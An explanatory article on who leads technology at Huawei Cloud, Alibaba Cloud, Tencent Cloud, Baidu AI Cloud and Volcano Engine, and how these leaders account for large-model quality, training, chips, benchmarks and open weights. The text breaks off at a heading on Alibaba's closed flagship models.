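# Technical heads of Chinese cloud providers and their views on large models

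## Who leads technology at the five cloud providers

Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu AI Cloud and Volcano Engine are the cloud-computing businesses of five Chinese technology companies. Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the other four are named after their parent companies. All five rent computing power to other organisations and sell access to large AI models developed within the same company. Their technical heads are the people who lead technology or AI research for each provider, whatever their title. They often talk in public about where large models are going, mostly at company events and in speeches that also launch a product.

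The technical heads' titles need dates because Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent all reorganised their cloud or AI work between August 2025 and July 2026, and several prominent people left or changed jobs. Old biographies that list former posts as current still circulate.

### What a cloud provider sells, and who answers for it

A cloud provider runs data centres and charges customers for using them. ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei Cloud Review and Global Sales Partner Policies for 2026* sorts Huawei's services into the usual industry categories. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers and storage. Platform as a service adds tools for building and running the customer's own programs, and software as a service gives the customer a finished program over the internet. The blog ranks Huawei Cloud second in China by market share, behind Alibaba Cloud.

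These companies now also sell large models. A large model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. The most familiar example is a language model, which reads and writes text. Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from broad data. Post-training then adapts the model to instructions, particular tasks or an industry. Each parent company has its own main family of models: Pangu at Huawei, Qwen at Alibaba, Hunyuan at Tencent, ERNIE at Baidu and Doubao at ByteDance.

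Customers usually reach such a model through model as a service (MaaS), in which the provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The price is normally set per token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads and produces. Some models also have open weights, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run or modify the model. Much of the providers' sales effort in 2026 goes to agents, which are systems built on a model that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

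Cloud providers can offer much more than access to models. In June 2025 Huawei Cloud (2025) offered general and industry-specific Pangu models, along with training data, tools for data engineering and training, "judge" models for particular industries, and evaluation platforms. Customers were meant to use these to train their own versions. The Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences trained one for crop breeding on scientific literature and biological data.

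Several people at a cloud provider can plausibly claim to lead its technology. A cloud president or chief executive is responsible for the business, including its customers, staff and profits. A chief technology officer (CTO) directs engineering and usually the technical side of the products. A chief scientist sets the direction of research, with anything from a large department to hardly any staff. The head of a model lab manages the people who train the models. These descriptions are rough because companies use the titles as they like. Even a president may have a boss inside the cloud business. Qiu Yuepeng became president of Tencent Cloud in 2014, but when Tencent later made him chief operating officer of its wider Cloud and Smart Industries Group, he reported to that group's chief executive, Dowson Tong, according to Lu's *Tencent names new cloud COO*.

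Whether a person's post is in the cloud business or at the parent company affects how much weight their views on models deserve. A cloud CTO may have no authority over the model that the cloud sells. At Huawei and Tencent, the people who train the main models have worked outside the cloud unit, and a chief scientist at the parent company may never have run a cloud service.

### Huawei

Tian Qi is no longer chief AI scientist of Huawei Cloud, though lists often still give him that title. His homepage, last updated in March 2026, lists the cloud post as a former one and his current job as chief AI scientist of Huawei's Consumer Business Group, which makes phones and other devices. He also directs the Guangming Laboratory in Shenzhen.

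Tian was probably the cloud unit's chief AI scientist from about 2020 until some time in 2024. The homepage gives the years 2018 to 2024 in a sentence that names both the cloud post and an earlier job as chief scientist for computer vision at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory. A 2024 conference biography, SIGGRAPH Asia's *Qi Tian*, dates the Noah's Ark job from 2018 to 2020 and has Tian still at the cloud unit. The 2024 end date holds if the homepage's range covers both jobs, but the wording leaves room for a later departure. The sources only establish that Tian left between the 2024 biography and March 2026.

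The biography also places Tian at "Huawei Cloud & AI", a name that outlasted the company's Cloud & AI business group. In January 2021, Huawei chose Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, to run the group (Li, 2021, *Huawei Chooses Company Veteran Richard Yu to Head Cloud & AI Division*). Three months later, Huawei closed the group, which had existed for only 14 months, and divided its activities between two units, according to Caixin's *Huawei Deactivates AI and Cloud Business Group in Restructuring* (2021).

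Tian came to Huawei from academia. He earned a first degree in electronic engineering at Tsinghua and a doctorate at the University of Illinois, then taught computer science at the University of Texas at San Antonio from 2002 to 2019. At Huawei he led the team that built the Pangu series, including the forecasting model Pangu-Weather.

The CTO post is harder to track. At Huawei's developer conference in June 2025, Zhang Yuxin appeared as Huawei Cloud's CTO and presented a platform for building agents. Zhang Ping'an, then the unit's chief executive, launched the new models under the Huawei Cloud name, but Wang Yunhe, the director of Huawei's Noah's Ark research lab, explained their architecture.

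That arrangement lasted only months. In August 2025 Zhang Ping'an ordered a restructuring that merged or dissolved dozens of sub-departments. On 18 October, Huawei's disciplinary committee reportedly penalised the cloud unit's senior managers after finding falsified data and economic misconduct in the unit. Liang wrote in *Huawei Cloud CEO demoted over data falsification scandal* that the committee demoted Zhang Ping'an by three levels and the CTO by two, the latter for inadequate management oversight. Liang calls the CTO Bruno Zhang, which is apparently Zhang Yuxin's English name. A demotion in grade does not necessarily mean losing a post, and Zhang Ping'an's next title was grander.

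By 1 December Huawei had made him chairman of the cloud unit and given the chief executive's job to Zhou Yuefeng, who had run the data storage product line. The same reshuffle moved the cloud unit's research and development to Huawei's ICT (information and communications technology) organisation. KrASIA's *Huawei Cloud reshuffles leadership* (2025) reports that this organisation now oversees five cloud product lines, including one for data and AI. The article names no CTO, and it remains unconfirmed whether Zhang Yuxin kept the title, someone else took it over or Huawei dropped it. The title may matter less now anyway, because the engineers a cloud CTO would ordinarily direct report to another part of Huawei.

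Huawei Cloud's business leadership is clearer. 环球网's *华为云AI战略升级*, from March 2026, names Hu Yuhai as president of Huawei's public cloud and Zhou as chief executive of Huawei Cloud. Zhou, who uses the name Peter Zhou in English, still held that post when he gave a keynote at Huawei Connect, the company's annual event, on 18 September 2026, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026). The release also lists him as a director of Huawei's board.

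On 29 September 2025, Huawei appointed Richard Yu director of its Investment Review Board, which sets the research budget, approves major projects and allocates resources. *Huawei Entrusts Richard Yu With Another Executive Role to Oversee AI Strategy* (Li, 2025), based on an internal letter signed by the founder, Ren Zhengfei, says the role put Yu in charge of AI strategy. An insider interpreted the appointment as a shift from technology-driven to commercially driven AI work, with closer scrutiny of research that had no near-term market. The appointment gave Yu power over Pangu's budget and priorities, but it is weaker evidence that he ran the Pangu team. Yu also remained chairman and chief executive of the Consumer Business Group, so when Tian left the cloud business, he moved into Yu's part of the company.

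Wang Yunhe seems to have remained the day-to-day leader of Pangu. When Huawei announced on 20 March 2026 that it would open-source the model, Wang attended as project leader. Eight days later he confirmed that he had resigned. He had risen quickly at Huawei. He interned at Noah's Ark in 2017, received a doctorate from Peking University and a permanent job in 2018, and became director in March 2025. His start-up, Jiyuan Lvdong, develops agents and was valued at 100 million dollars in its first funding round, according to *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026). Han Kai left his post as a chief researcher at Noah's Ark to become the start-up's CTO.

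### Alibaba

Li Feifei became CTO of Alibaba Cloud on 8 April 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set up a company-wide technology committee under his own leadership that day and chose Li to lead cloud technology and AI infrastructure. Li replaced Zhou Jingren, who became chief AI architect and continued to lead Tongyi, the unit that builds the Qwen models, as Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reported.

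Alibaba's Li Feifei is a man with a background in databases, not Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet image dataset, although their names are the same in Chinese. Before his promotion he was a vice president of Alibaba Group and ran the cloud unit's database business. In *人事动荡余波未定，阿里云新战略能兑现吗？*, a column on Alibaba's personnel troubles, 铑科技 (2026) doubts that this background is enough for the job. It says he has solid engineering experience but little direct contact with large-model research. It argues that a cloud CTO now has to judge between the needs of the model, chip and infrastructure teams, on questions such as how the traffic between agents should affect chip design or how quickly new models will require new machines.

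The objection has some force, but it concerns a job that Eddie Wu did not give to Li alone in his April letter. According to the same column, the letter put Zhou in the architect's role, gave Li the cloud's technology and AI infrastructure, and made Wu Zeming responsible for the company's business technology platforms and the platform that runs models for users. Decisions that span these areas would presumably go to the committee, and so to Eddie Wu. Li has since represented the infrastructure side in public. He spoke as CTO at an Alibaba Cloud forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (赵, *阿里云WAIC论坛*), and in September he gave his first speech as CTO at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's yearly showcase.

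Zhou had combined cloud and model work for much longer. A former research partner at Microsoft, he joined Alibaba in 2016 as chief scientist of the cloud unit. In late 2022 he became both the unit's CTO and head of the Tongyi lab, and in October 2025 he entered the Alibaba Partnership, the small group of executives that steers the company. Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) gives these dates. Until April 2026, then, statements from Alibaba Cloud's CTO also came from the person responsible for Qwen.

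The split followed the departure of two leaders from the Qwen team. On 4 March 2026 Lin Junyang, its best-known technical leader, announced on social media that he was stepping down, and the head of post-training, Yu Bowen, left shortly afterwards. An Alibaba insider attributed Lin's departure to changes in his responsibilities as Qwen grew from a model project into a priority for the whole company. *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (Li, 2026) reported that, the day after Lin's announcement, Eddie Wu told staff that Zhou would continue to lead Tongyi, and that Wu created a support group to find resources for model development across Alibaba.

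In March, Alibaba formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, led directly by Eddie Wu. On 8 June it merged the Tongyi unit, which Zhou had been leading, with another team, the Future Life Lab, to form Token Foundry. Just before the Apsara Conference in September, the company confirmed that Liu Dayiheng leads the Qwen language-model project within Token Foundry, and people in the industry saw him as Lin's real successor, according to 叶 (2026), in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. Zhou's title of chief AI architect dates from April, but what he has run since June remains unconfirmed.

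### Tencent

Tencent's best-known technical figure, Yao Shunyu, works outside Tencent Cloud. He joined the company from OpenAI in September 2025, and on 17 December Tencent named him chief AI scientist. That post is in the office of the parent company's chief executive and president, and Yao reports to the president, Martin Lau. He also took charge of the Technology Engineering Group's departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, and for that work he reports to the group's president, Lu Shan. *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026) describes both reporting lines. Neither includes Dowson Tong, who heads the cloud business.

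Yao studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Princeton before joining OpenAI in 2024. He is best known for his research on agents. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) credits him with ReAct, a 2022 proposal that an agent should reason before it acts, and with work on SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents.

His remit has grown since. From April 2025, Tencent developed language models and multimodal models (which handle images, video and sound as well as text) in two parallel teams (李, 2026, *姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统*). On 23 July 2026 the company merged them into a single foundation model department under Yao. That made him responsible for the whole Hunyuan range, from text to three-dimensional scenes, according to 黄 (2026) in *腾讯再调内部AI架构*. Because he manages a model lab as well as holding the title of chief scientist, his remarks about training carry more weight than they would from the title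 alone.

Tong is senior executive vice president of Tencent and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group. He held both titles at the company's digital ecosystem conference on 29 October 2026, which 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯汤道生：过去一年，腾讯云海外AI需求实现三位数增长*. He depends on Yao's models but does not manage him. Tencent launched the language model Hy3 in July and offers it to outside customers partly through TokenHub, a Tencent Cloud platform unrelated to Alibaba's similarly named business group. Tong publicly praised Yao's work a month before the launch.

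Tencent Cloud has its own CTO, Wang Huixing, who is also a Tencent vice president. He spoke as CTO at the October conference about WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, according to IT168's *腾讯王慧星：不绑定模型与工具，打造一个更开放的WorkBuddy生态* (2026). He was already CTO when InfoQ interviewed him some years ago. By then he had spent 17 years at Tencent, part of them designing the systems behind the messaging service QQ and the social network Qzone.

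Wang's responsibilities widened in spring 2026 through two changes within ten days of each other, according to news items on DoNews' *腾讯云* page. In late March Tencent Cloud moved its Product Department Three, with part of its business in computing for model training, from Wu Yunsheng to Wang. In early April it created Product Department Six under Wang to develop and sell WorkBuddy and the coding agent CodeBuddy. The formal responsibilities of Tencent's two technical heads barely overlap. Yao makes the models, and Wang builds cloud products that run on them and on models from other developers.

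### Baidu

Shen Dou leads Baidu's cloud business, which the company also calls Baidu Intelligent Cloud. In May 2026 he was executive vice president of Baidu and president of the cloud unit, according to a report from Baidu's AI developer conference (Internet Info Agency, 2026). He speaks about technology as the head of a business. At the conference he promoted the unit's work, announcing that it had supported the delivery of more than 20 million new cars with driver-assistance systems in the previous year, with a package ranging from chips and cloud infrastructure to models and simulation.

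Wang Haifeng became Baidu's CTO in 2019, a company-wide post that is separate from the cloud unit's technical post and covers much more than the cloud. It is unconfirmed whether he still holds the post in December 2026, so it is safest to date each remark that is quoted with his title.

### ByteDance

ByteDance separates sales from model development, much as Tencent does. Its subsidiary Volcano Engine handles sales, and released the Doubao 1.6 model in June 2025 together with 12 products for developing agents. Seed, a research team outside the cloud unit, builds the models. Tan Dai was president of Volcano Engine in 2025. Wu Yonghui, a former senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance early that year to lead research at Seed. Tan's role is therefore comparable to Shen Dou's or Dowson Tong's, while Wu's is closer to Yao Shunyu's.

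Both names need checking against later events. An August 2026 headline in 雷峰网's *张建锋* collection compares the integration of Volcano Engine and Feishu, ByteDance's office software, to Alibaba's troubled attempt to combine its cloud with the office app DingTalk. Such mergers tend to change the top posts. It is also unconfirmed whether Volcano Engine has its own CTO or chief scientist.

### Posts and dates

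A date after "in post" is the latest date for which a source shows the person holding that post. A dash marks a post that has no dated source from 2026.

| Company | Person | Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Zhou Yuefeng | Chief executive, Huawei Cloud | By 1 December 2025; in post September 2026 | KrASIA; Media OutReach Newswire |
| Huawei | Zhang Yuxin | CTO, Huawei Cloud | In post June 2025; unconfirmed since the December reshuffle | Huawei Cloud |
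| Huawei | Tian Qi | Chief AI scientist, Consumer Business Group | In post March 2026 | Tian |
| Alibaba | Li Feifei | CTO, Alibaba Cloud | From 8 April 2026; in post September 2026 | Caixin; 铑科技 |
| Alibaba | Zhou Jingren | Chief AI architect, Alibaba Group | From 8 April 2026; role since June unconfirmed | Caixin |
| Alibaba | Liu Dayiheng | Head of the Qwen language-model project | Confirmed September 2026 | 叶 |
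| Tencent | Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist, Tencent | From 17 December 2025; in post July 2026 | Caixin; 黄 |
| Tencent | Dowson Tong | Chief executive, Cloud and Smart Industries Group | In post October 2026 | 韦 |
| Tencent | Wang Huixing | CTO, Tencent Cloud | In post October 2026 | IT168 |
| Baidu | Shen Dou | President, Baidu AI Cloud | In post May 2026 | Internet Info Agency |
| Baidu | Wang Haifeng | CTO, Baidu | From 2019; unconfirmed for 2026 | – |
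| ByteDance | Tan Dai | President, Volcano Engine | In post 2025; unconfirmed for 2026 | – |
| ByteDance | Wu Yonghui | Head of research, Seed | From early 2025; unconfirmed for 2026 | – |

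## What they say makes a large model better

The technical heads explain a model's quality in different ways, and most credit something their own company has plenty of. Later events have tested several of these explanations.

### Tian Qi's case for general models

Tian Qi, who led the team behind Huawei's first Pangu models, makes the oldest of these arguments. On his homepage, he writes that AI "will never be successful" if engineers keep customising an algorithm for each use, because of the labour involved. A company that wanted to spot faults on a production line and also read invoices used to need two projects, and little of the work on one helped with the other. With a pre-trained model, the developer does most of the work once and then adapts the model to each job.

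Few people in the industry would now disagree with Tian. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, made nearly the same point in June 2026, when he contrasted today's general method of pre-training and post-training with older systems that could only translate or play Go. But Tian's main example may not support the argument.

### Pangu-Weather

Tian's example is Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model that he and five colleagues at Huawei Cloud published in *Nature* in July 2023 (Bi, Xie and colleagues, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*). Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physics equations, which can take hours on a supercomputer. The team instead trained Pangu-Weather on ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a physics-based model.

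The training data consisted of 341,880 hourly snapshots of the globe from 1979 to 2017. Each snapshot has 69 values at every point of a quarter-degree grid, a spacing of about 28 kilometres at the equator. The values cover temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, near the surface and at 13 levels above it. The network takes one snapshot as input and predicts a later one.

The team trained four separate networks, which predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, always choosing the longest step that fits in the time remaining. A 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

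The long steps matter because every step adds an error, and the next step starts from the flawed result. A seven-day forecast takes 7 steps of 24 hours or 168 steps of one hour. Suppose each one-hour step adds an error of size *e*, and each 24-hour step, which is harder to predict, adds an error of size *E*. If all the errors push the same way, the totals after a week are 168*e* and 7*E*, so the long steps give a more accurate forecast as long as *E* is less than 24 times *e*. If the errors are random and partly cancel out, the totals grow with the square root of the number of steps, and *E* must be less than about 4.9 times *e*. This arithmetic leaves out the fact that the atmosphere also magnifies small errors over time.

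Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make the predicted weather jump between one hour and the next, because a 24-hour forecast comes from a single step, while a 23-hour forecast comes from six steps through the other three networks.

The team tested Pangu-Weather on weather from 2018 against the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Pangu-Weather's errors were typically about 10% lower, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster. On a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern five days ahead, its error was 296.7, against 333.7 for the IFS. For 88 tropical cyclones, its five-day forecasts of the storm's centre were off by 196 kilometres on average, against 272 for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

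Part of that lead came from a better starting point. Pangu-Weather began each forecast from ERA5, which uses later observations, whereas the IFS began from the data available at the time. The Pangu-Weather paper calls the cyclone comparison "somewhat unfair", and *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) estimates that the later observations added about six hours of forecasting skill. When Pangu-Weather started from ECMWF's operational data, it roughly matched the IFS for the first three days. From the third day to the tenth, it was only marginally better than the IFS and significantly worse than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions.

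Bonavita works at ECMWF, whose system Huawei said it had beaten. He concedes that the switch of starting data may have slightly handicapped Pangu-Weather, but his other main criticism doesn't depend on that. He found that the forecasts lost detail at scales below about 500 to 700 kilometres, far coarser than the grid would lead one to expect. More than five days ahead, Pangu-Weather underestimated the strength of Typhoon Doksuri by more than the IFS did. It forecast a central pressure of 986 hectopascals and the IFS forecast 957, while the actual pressure was 944 (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

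The blurring follows from the training, which rewards a low average error. If a storm might pass to the north or the south, a weak storm spread over both paths is often the safest guess. This makes it hard to judge forecasts of extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangu-Weather and two other AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when only record-breaking events were scored, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models predicted too few records and missed real ones, while the physics-based model predicted more and raised more false alarms.

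ECMWF has since built its own AI system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which it began running in February 2025. It added a 51-member ensemble that July (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS beats the IFS on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. A second version adds ECMWF's first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover. Pangu-Weather is no longer the leading system, but later results have largely supported the central claim behind it, that a model trained on past weather could forecast better than physics-based models.

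Pangu-Weather is still an awkward example for Tian's argument. It handles only weather, and its designers rebuilt a standard image-processing network to suit the Earth's geometry, which is the kind of custom work Tian wants engineers to stop doing. The model is general only within its field. For instance, it can track cyclones without a separate cyclone model.

### Richard Yu's admission

Huawei was early with general-purpose Pangu models too, but the results disappointed its own management. On 12 June 2026 Richard Yu told Huawei's developer conference that the company had launched Pangu before the world knew what a large model was. He said Pangu had then not done well, for various reasons, and that this should not have happened. He also said that Huawei had put him in charge of Pangu just before the National Day holiday in 2025, and promised to make it number one in China and then in the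 world.

In *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了*, a report on the speech, 黄昱 (2026) traces the problem to Huawei's early strategy. Huawei designed Pangu to serve industries first and gave less attention to consumers. From 2023 the competition moved towards general ability and winning over outside developers, and Pangu never became a familiar product. On that reading, Pangu's trouble doesn't count against Tian's case for general models, because Huawei had the idea of general models early but then concentrated on specialised uses. Yu shares some responsibility for that start, since he announced the first Pangu models in 2021 while running the cloud unit.

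Yu said that a good model needs algorithms, computing power and data, and strong engineering to combine them. He was most specific about computing power. Huawei makes the Ascend AI chips, but he said other Chinese companies had taken so many that Huawei had too few left to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. His explanation is also good publicity for Ascend, because it implies that the chips are in high demand.

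The new openPangu 2.0 models fit the constraint. The larger one, Pro, has 505 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion for each token. The smaller one, Flash, has 92 billion and uses 6 billion. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which divide the network into many parts and send each token through only a few, so a large model takes much less computation to run. IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the models process up to twice as much per Ascend chip as other leading open models. Pro is smaller than the 718-billion-parameter model that headed the Pangu range in March.

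Huawei released Pro on 31 July, and its technical report gives little support to Yu's talk of world leadership. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) notes that Huawei published no comparison with other companies' models in the report and admitted a clear gap with the best ones on complex software work. The report also describes internal experiments in which models with sound basic knowledge and reasoning learned agent tasks more easily, and practice on complex agent tasks then improved basic skills such as following instructions. If that holds generally, the early and late stages of training complement each other as sources of quality.

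### Engineering the whole system

Zhou Jingren would probably have agreed with Yu about engineering, though he spoke from a stronger position. At the Apsara Conference in September 2025, when he ran both Alibaba Cloud's technology and the Qwen lab, he described the race as a contest to iterate fastest. According to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud Chief Technology Officer Zhou Jingren* (2025), his reason was that each new model depends on data, experiments, training software and distributing work across many machines. A weakness in any of these delays the next version. A lab that can finish an experiment in a day can try about seven times as many ideas as one that needs a week.

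Zhou took the argument further on Chinese state television in January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, he credited Qwen's progress to a full set of technologies that Alibaba could improve together. The company had been building its cloud since 2009 and researching large models since 2018, and he said few companies worldwide were strong in both.

The first claim is more convincing than the second. Training a large model takes good engineering, but the developer doesn't have to own a big cloud business. DeepSeek and Zhipu don't own one, and Huawei Cloud sells access to their models as leading products alongside Qwen. Zhou also had an obvious reason to say that models and cloud services belong together, because Alibaba sells both. Three months later Alibaba put different people in charge of the two, so improving them together now depends on how well those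 people cooperate.

### Post-training

Zhou Yuefeng, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, said at a conference for Huawei's business partners on 20 March 2026 that post-training had become the deciding factor in competition between models. He argued that general models have broad knowledge but lack practical knowledge of particular industries, which post-training can supply.

Wallstreetcn's *Huawei Cloud CEO Zhou Yuefeng* (2026) describes the tools Huawei Cloud sells for this work. A customer can first continue pre-training the model on documents from its industry. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, and finally reinforcement learning lets it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. A bank might continue pre-training on its rulebooks, fine-tune on well-written loan assessments, and use reinforcement learning for cases with a checkable result.

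Zhou's claim is plausible for a company choosing between several good general models. The bank's own records may well help more than switching from one leading model to another. The claim is weaker as an account of what makes models good in general. Huawei's July report found that agent skills build on a sound base, and Yu was putting scarce chips into a new base model only months after Zhou spoke. The claim also suits Huawei Cloud's business, since the unit hosts more than 160 models, many from competitors, and needs something of its own to sell on top.

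There is also some tension with Tian's argument, because if every industry needs its own post-training, some of the labour he wanted to remove is still needed. It should be much less than building each system from scratch, but the Wallstreetcn report gives no figures for the cost or the improvement.

### Yao Shunyu's "second half"

Yao takes the importance of both training stages for granted. He said in a public conversation with Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, on 5 June 2026 that AI had entered a "second half". In his view, researchers spent decades looking for methods that worked and now have a general one, and the harder job is to find problems worth solving with it. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) gives a machine translation of the conversation.

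Yao thinks context and evaluation matter most at this stage. Context is the information a model receives about the user and the task. He argued that as models get better at turning complicated inputs into useful outputs, the advantage goes to whoever holds the original input, such as a company's internal records or data on what a user is doing at that moment. He also thinks tests need to resemble real use, because developers will improve whatever their tests measure.

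He said that people in China love to game leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. The test questions tend to be long, precise and self-contained, whereas real users often type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Tencent therefore releases preview versions partly to find basic faults that the rankings miss.

A benchmark, the fixed set of questions behind such a ranking, can mislead even when nobody intends to cheat. Its questions and answers often circulate online, where developers collect much of their training data, and a model may reproduce answers from that data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 1,000-question test without having been trained on them. If 200 of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will also solve 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. The extra eight points would vanish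 on new questions of the same difficulty. A developer can also inflate the score without any leak, by training on many imitations of the test questions or by keeping whichever version of the model happens to score best.

Critics have reportedly accused Tencent of tuning its older Hunyuan models to benchmarks in this way, but this is unconfirmed. Yao's remark was about Chinese AI in general. He came closest to addressing the accusation when he described Hy3, the first Hunyuan model developed under him. He said his team had completely rebuilt the infrastructure for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and had made massive changes to the data and evaluations to define "truer problems". That implies he was dissatisfied with the old tests, but it doesn't show that anyone trained on the answers.

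The rebuilding also qualifies Yao's main argument that the method is mature. Everyone may know the recipe, but Tencent still had to redo much of the basic work before it could compete. Yao more or less said so himself when he remarked that the algorithms were relatively simple and the difficulty lay in the infrastructure and data, which is close to Zhou Jingren's position. Yao added that decisions about hiring and release dates depended on taste. Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, attribute those decisions to the Hy3 model, but the transcript shows that Yao meant the people building it.

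His emphasis on context favours Tencent, which runs WeChat and many other widely used products, and he was speaking at a Tencent Cloud sales event. Tests based on real use also draw on private data, so outsiders can't repeat them. Public benchmarks are easier to game, but they let a customer compare two companies' models on the same questions.

### Baidu, from added knowledge to domestic chips

In May 2023 Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, was promoting another way to improve a model: adding knowledge to it. He presented ERNIE Bot, Baidu's competitor to ChatGPT at the time, as a "knowledge-enhanced" model. Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*, the company's own account, says that Baidu trained it on more than a trillion pieces of data and knowledge. Baidu also added "retrieval enhancement", in which the system looks up relevant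 documents before it answers. Wang demonstrated this by asking about scientific achievements announced at the opening of the conference where he was speaking, which were too recent for the model to have learned in training.

The idea that a model should look things up has lasted, and Yao's emphasis on context broadens it. But "knowledge-enhanced" no longer sets Baidu's models apart. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 33.5 trillion tokens of training data, a technique for skipping less relevant parts of long texts, and a training algorithm called Muon. Huawei used the same general design and algorithm for openPangu 2.0, with about 34 trillion tokens. The similarity between the two competitors' methods supports Yao's view that the basic method has matured.

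Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, has talked more about hardware. In May 2026 he announced that Baidu had trained an important version of ERNIE 5.1, the predecessor of ERNIE 5.5, entirely on Chinese hardware, using its own Kunlun P800 chips. He said the effective training rate was 97% and that clusters of ten thousand chips achieved more than 85% linear scaling, according to a brief report by Coinlive (2026).

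The effective training rate is normally the share of a training run's time in which the cluster makes progress. The rest is lost to breakdowns, restarts and repeating work done since the last save. Large clusters break down often. Even if each chip failed only once in five years, a cluster of ten thousand would have a failure about every four hours. A 30-day run at 97% would lose a little under 22 hours, which would be a good result.

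Linear scaling measures how much speed a cluster gains as it grows. Ideally, twice as many chips would train a model twice as fast, but chips spend time exchanging results and waiting for one another. At 85%, ten thousand chips do as much work as 8,500 would if they lost no time this way. The figure depends on the smaller cluster used as the baseline, which the report doesn't give.

Both numbers are evidence that Baidu can keep a large domestic cluster running efficiently, which matters when the best foreign chips are hard to get. They don't measure the speed of the chips or the quality of ERNIE 5.1, and a cluster of slow chips could score well on both. Baidu plans to release a faster training chip, the M300, in 2027. 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026) also reports plans for a system linking 1,024 chips, which Baidu says will support training models with five trillion parameters.

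## How they expect models to be released, used and paid for

Cloud providers have to decide whether to publish their models' weights, which users to build for and what to charge them for. Their technical heads disagree about much of this, and Alibaba has changed its approach to publishing weights more than once.

### Zhou Jingren's case for open weights

In brief remarks on open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's CTO, said the company wanted to help developers and businesses of all sizes and to stimulate the open-source community, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). His colleague Ye Jieping said that Alibaba had promised three years earlier to open its core models, and that Qwen was now open in every size and for every type of data, as 李 (2025) reported in *【2025WAIC】阿里云叶杰平*. That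 overstated Qwen's openness, because Alibaba was already withholding the weights of its largest models, the Max line.

Zhou had given his reasons more fully that April, in an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, published in English as Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. He expected models to become a basic input to production, and thought they would spread faster if companies could try them free and that outside developers would help improve them. The interviewer cited a remark by Harry Shum, a former Microsoft colleague of Zhou's, that the leading company always stays closed while the second-place company opens up. Zhou replied that staying closed was riskier. He thought open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster, and gave the Android phone system and the data-processing software Spark as examples.

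On state television in January 2026 he also argued that only a few companies can afford the computing that advanced AI needs, so a few giants could end up controlling the best technology unless they share it. Wang Qian, a customer whose company builds models for robots, gave a more practical reason for open models. He said the company's engineers take language and some vision abilities from other models and integrate them deeply into their own, which they can't do with a closed model. Nobody in Geopolitechs' transcript of the programme argues against open models, but the guests were Alibaba's customers.

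Zhou's favourite evidence is the number of derivative models, which are versions of Qwen that other people have altered, for instance by training them further on their own data. He counted more than 100,000 in April 2025 and about 180,000 in January 2026. By August Alibaba's count had passed 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). These counts show that many developers find Qwen worth adapting, which supports Zhou's point about participation. But they don't show how many of the derivatives anyone uses. They also don't show whether Alibaba should open its strongest models, since developers can only alter the ones it publishes.

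### Alibaba's closed flagships

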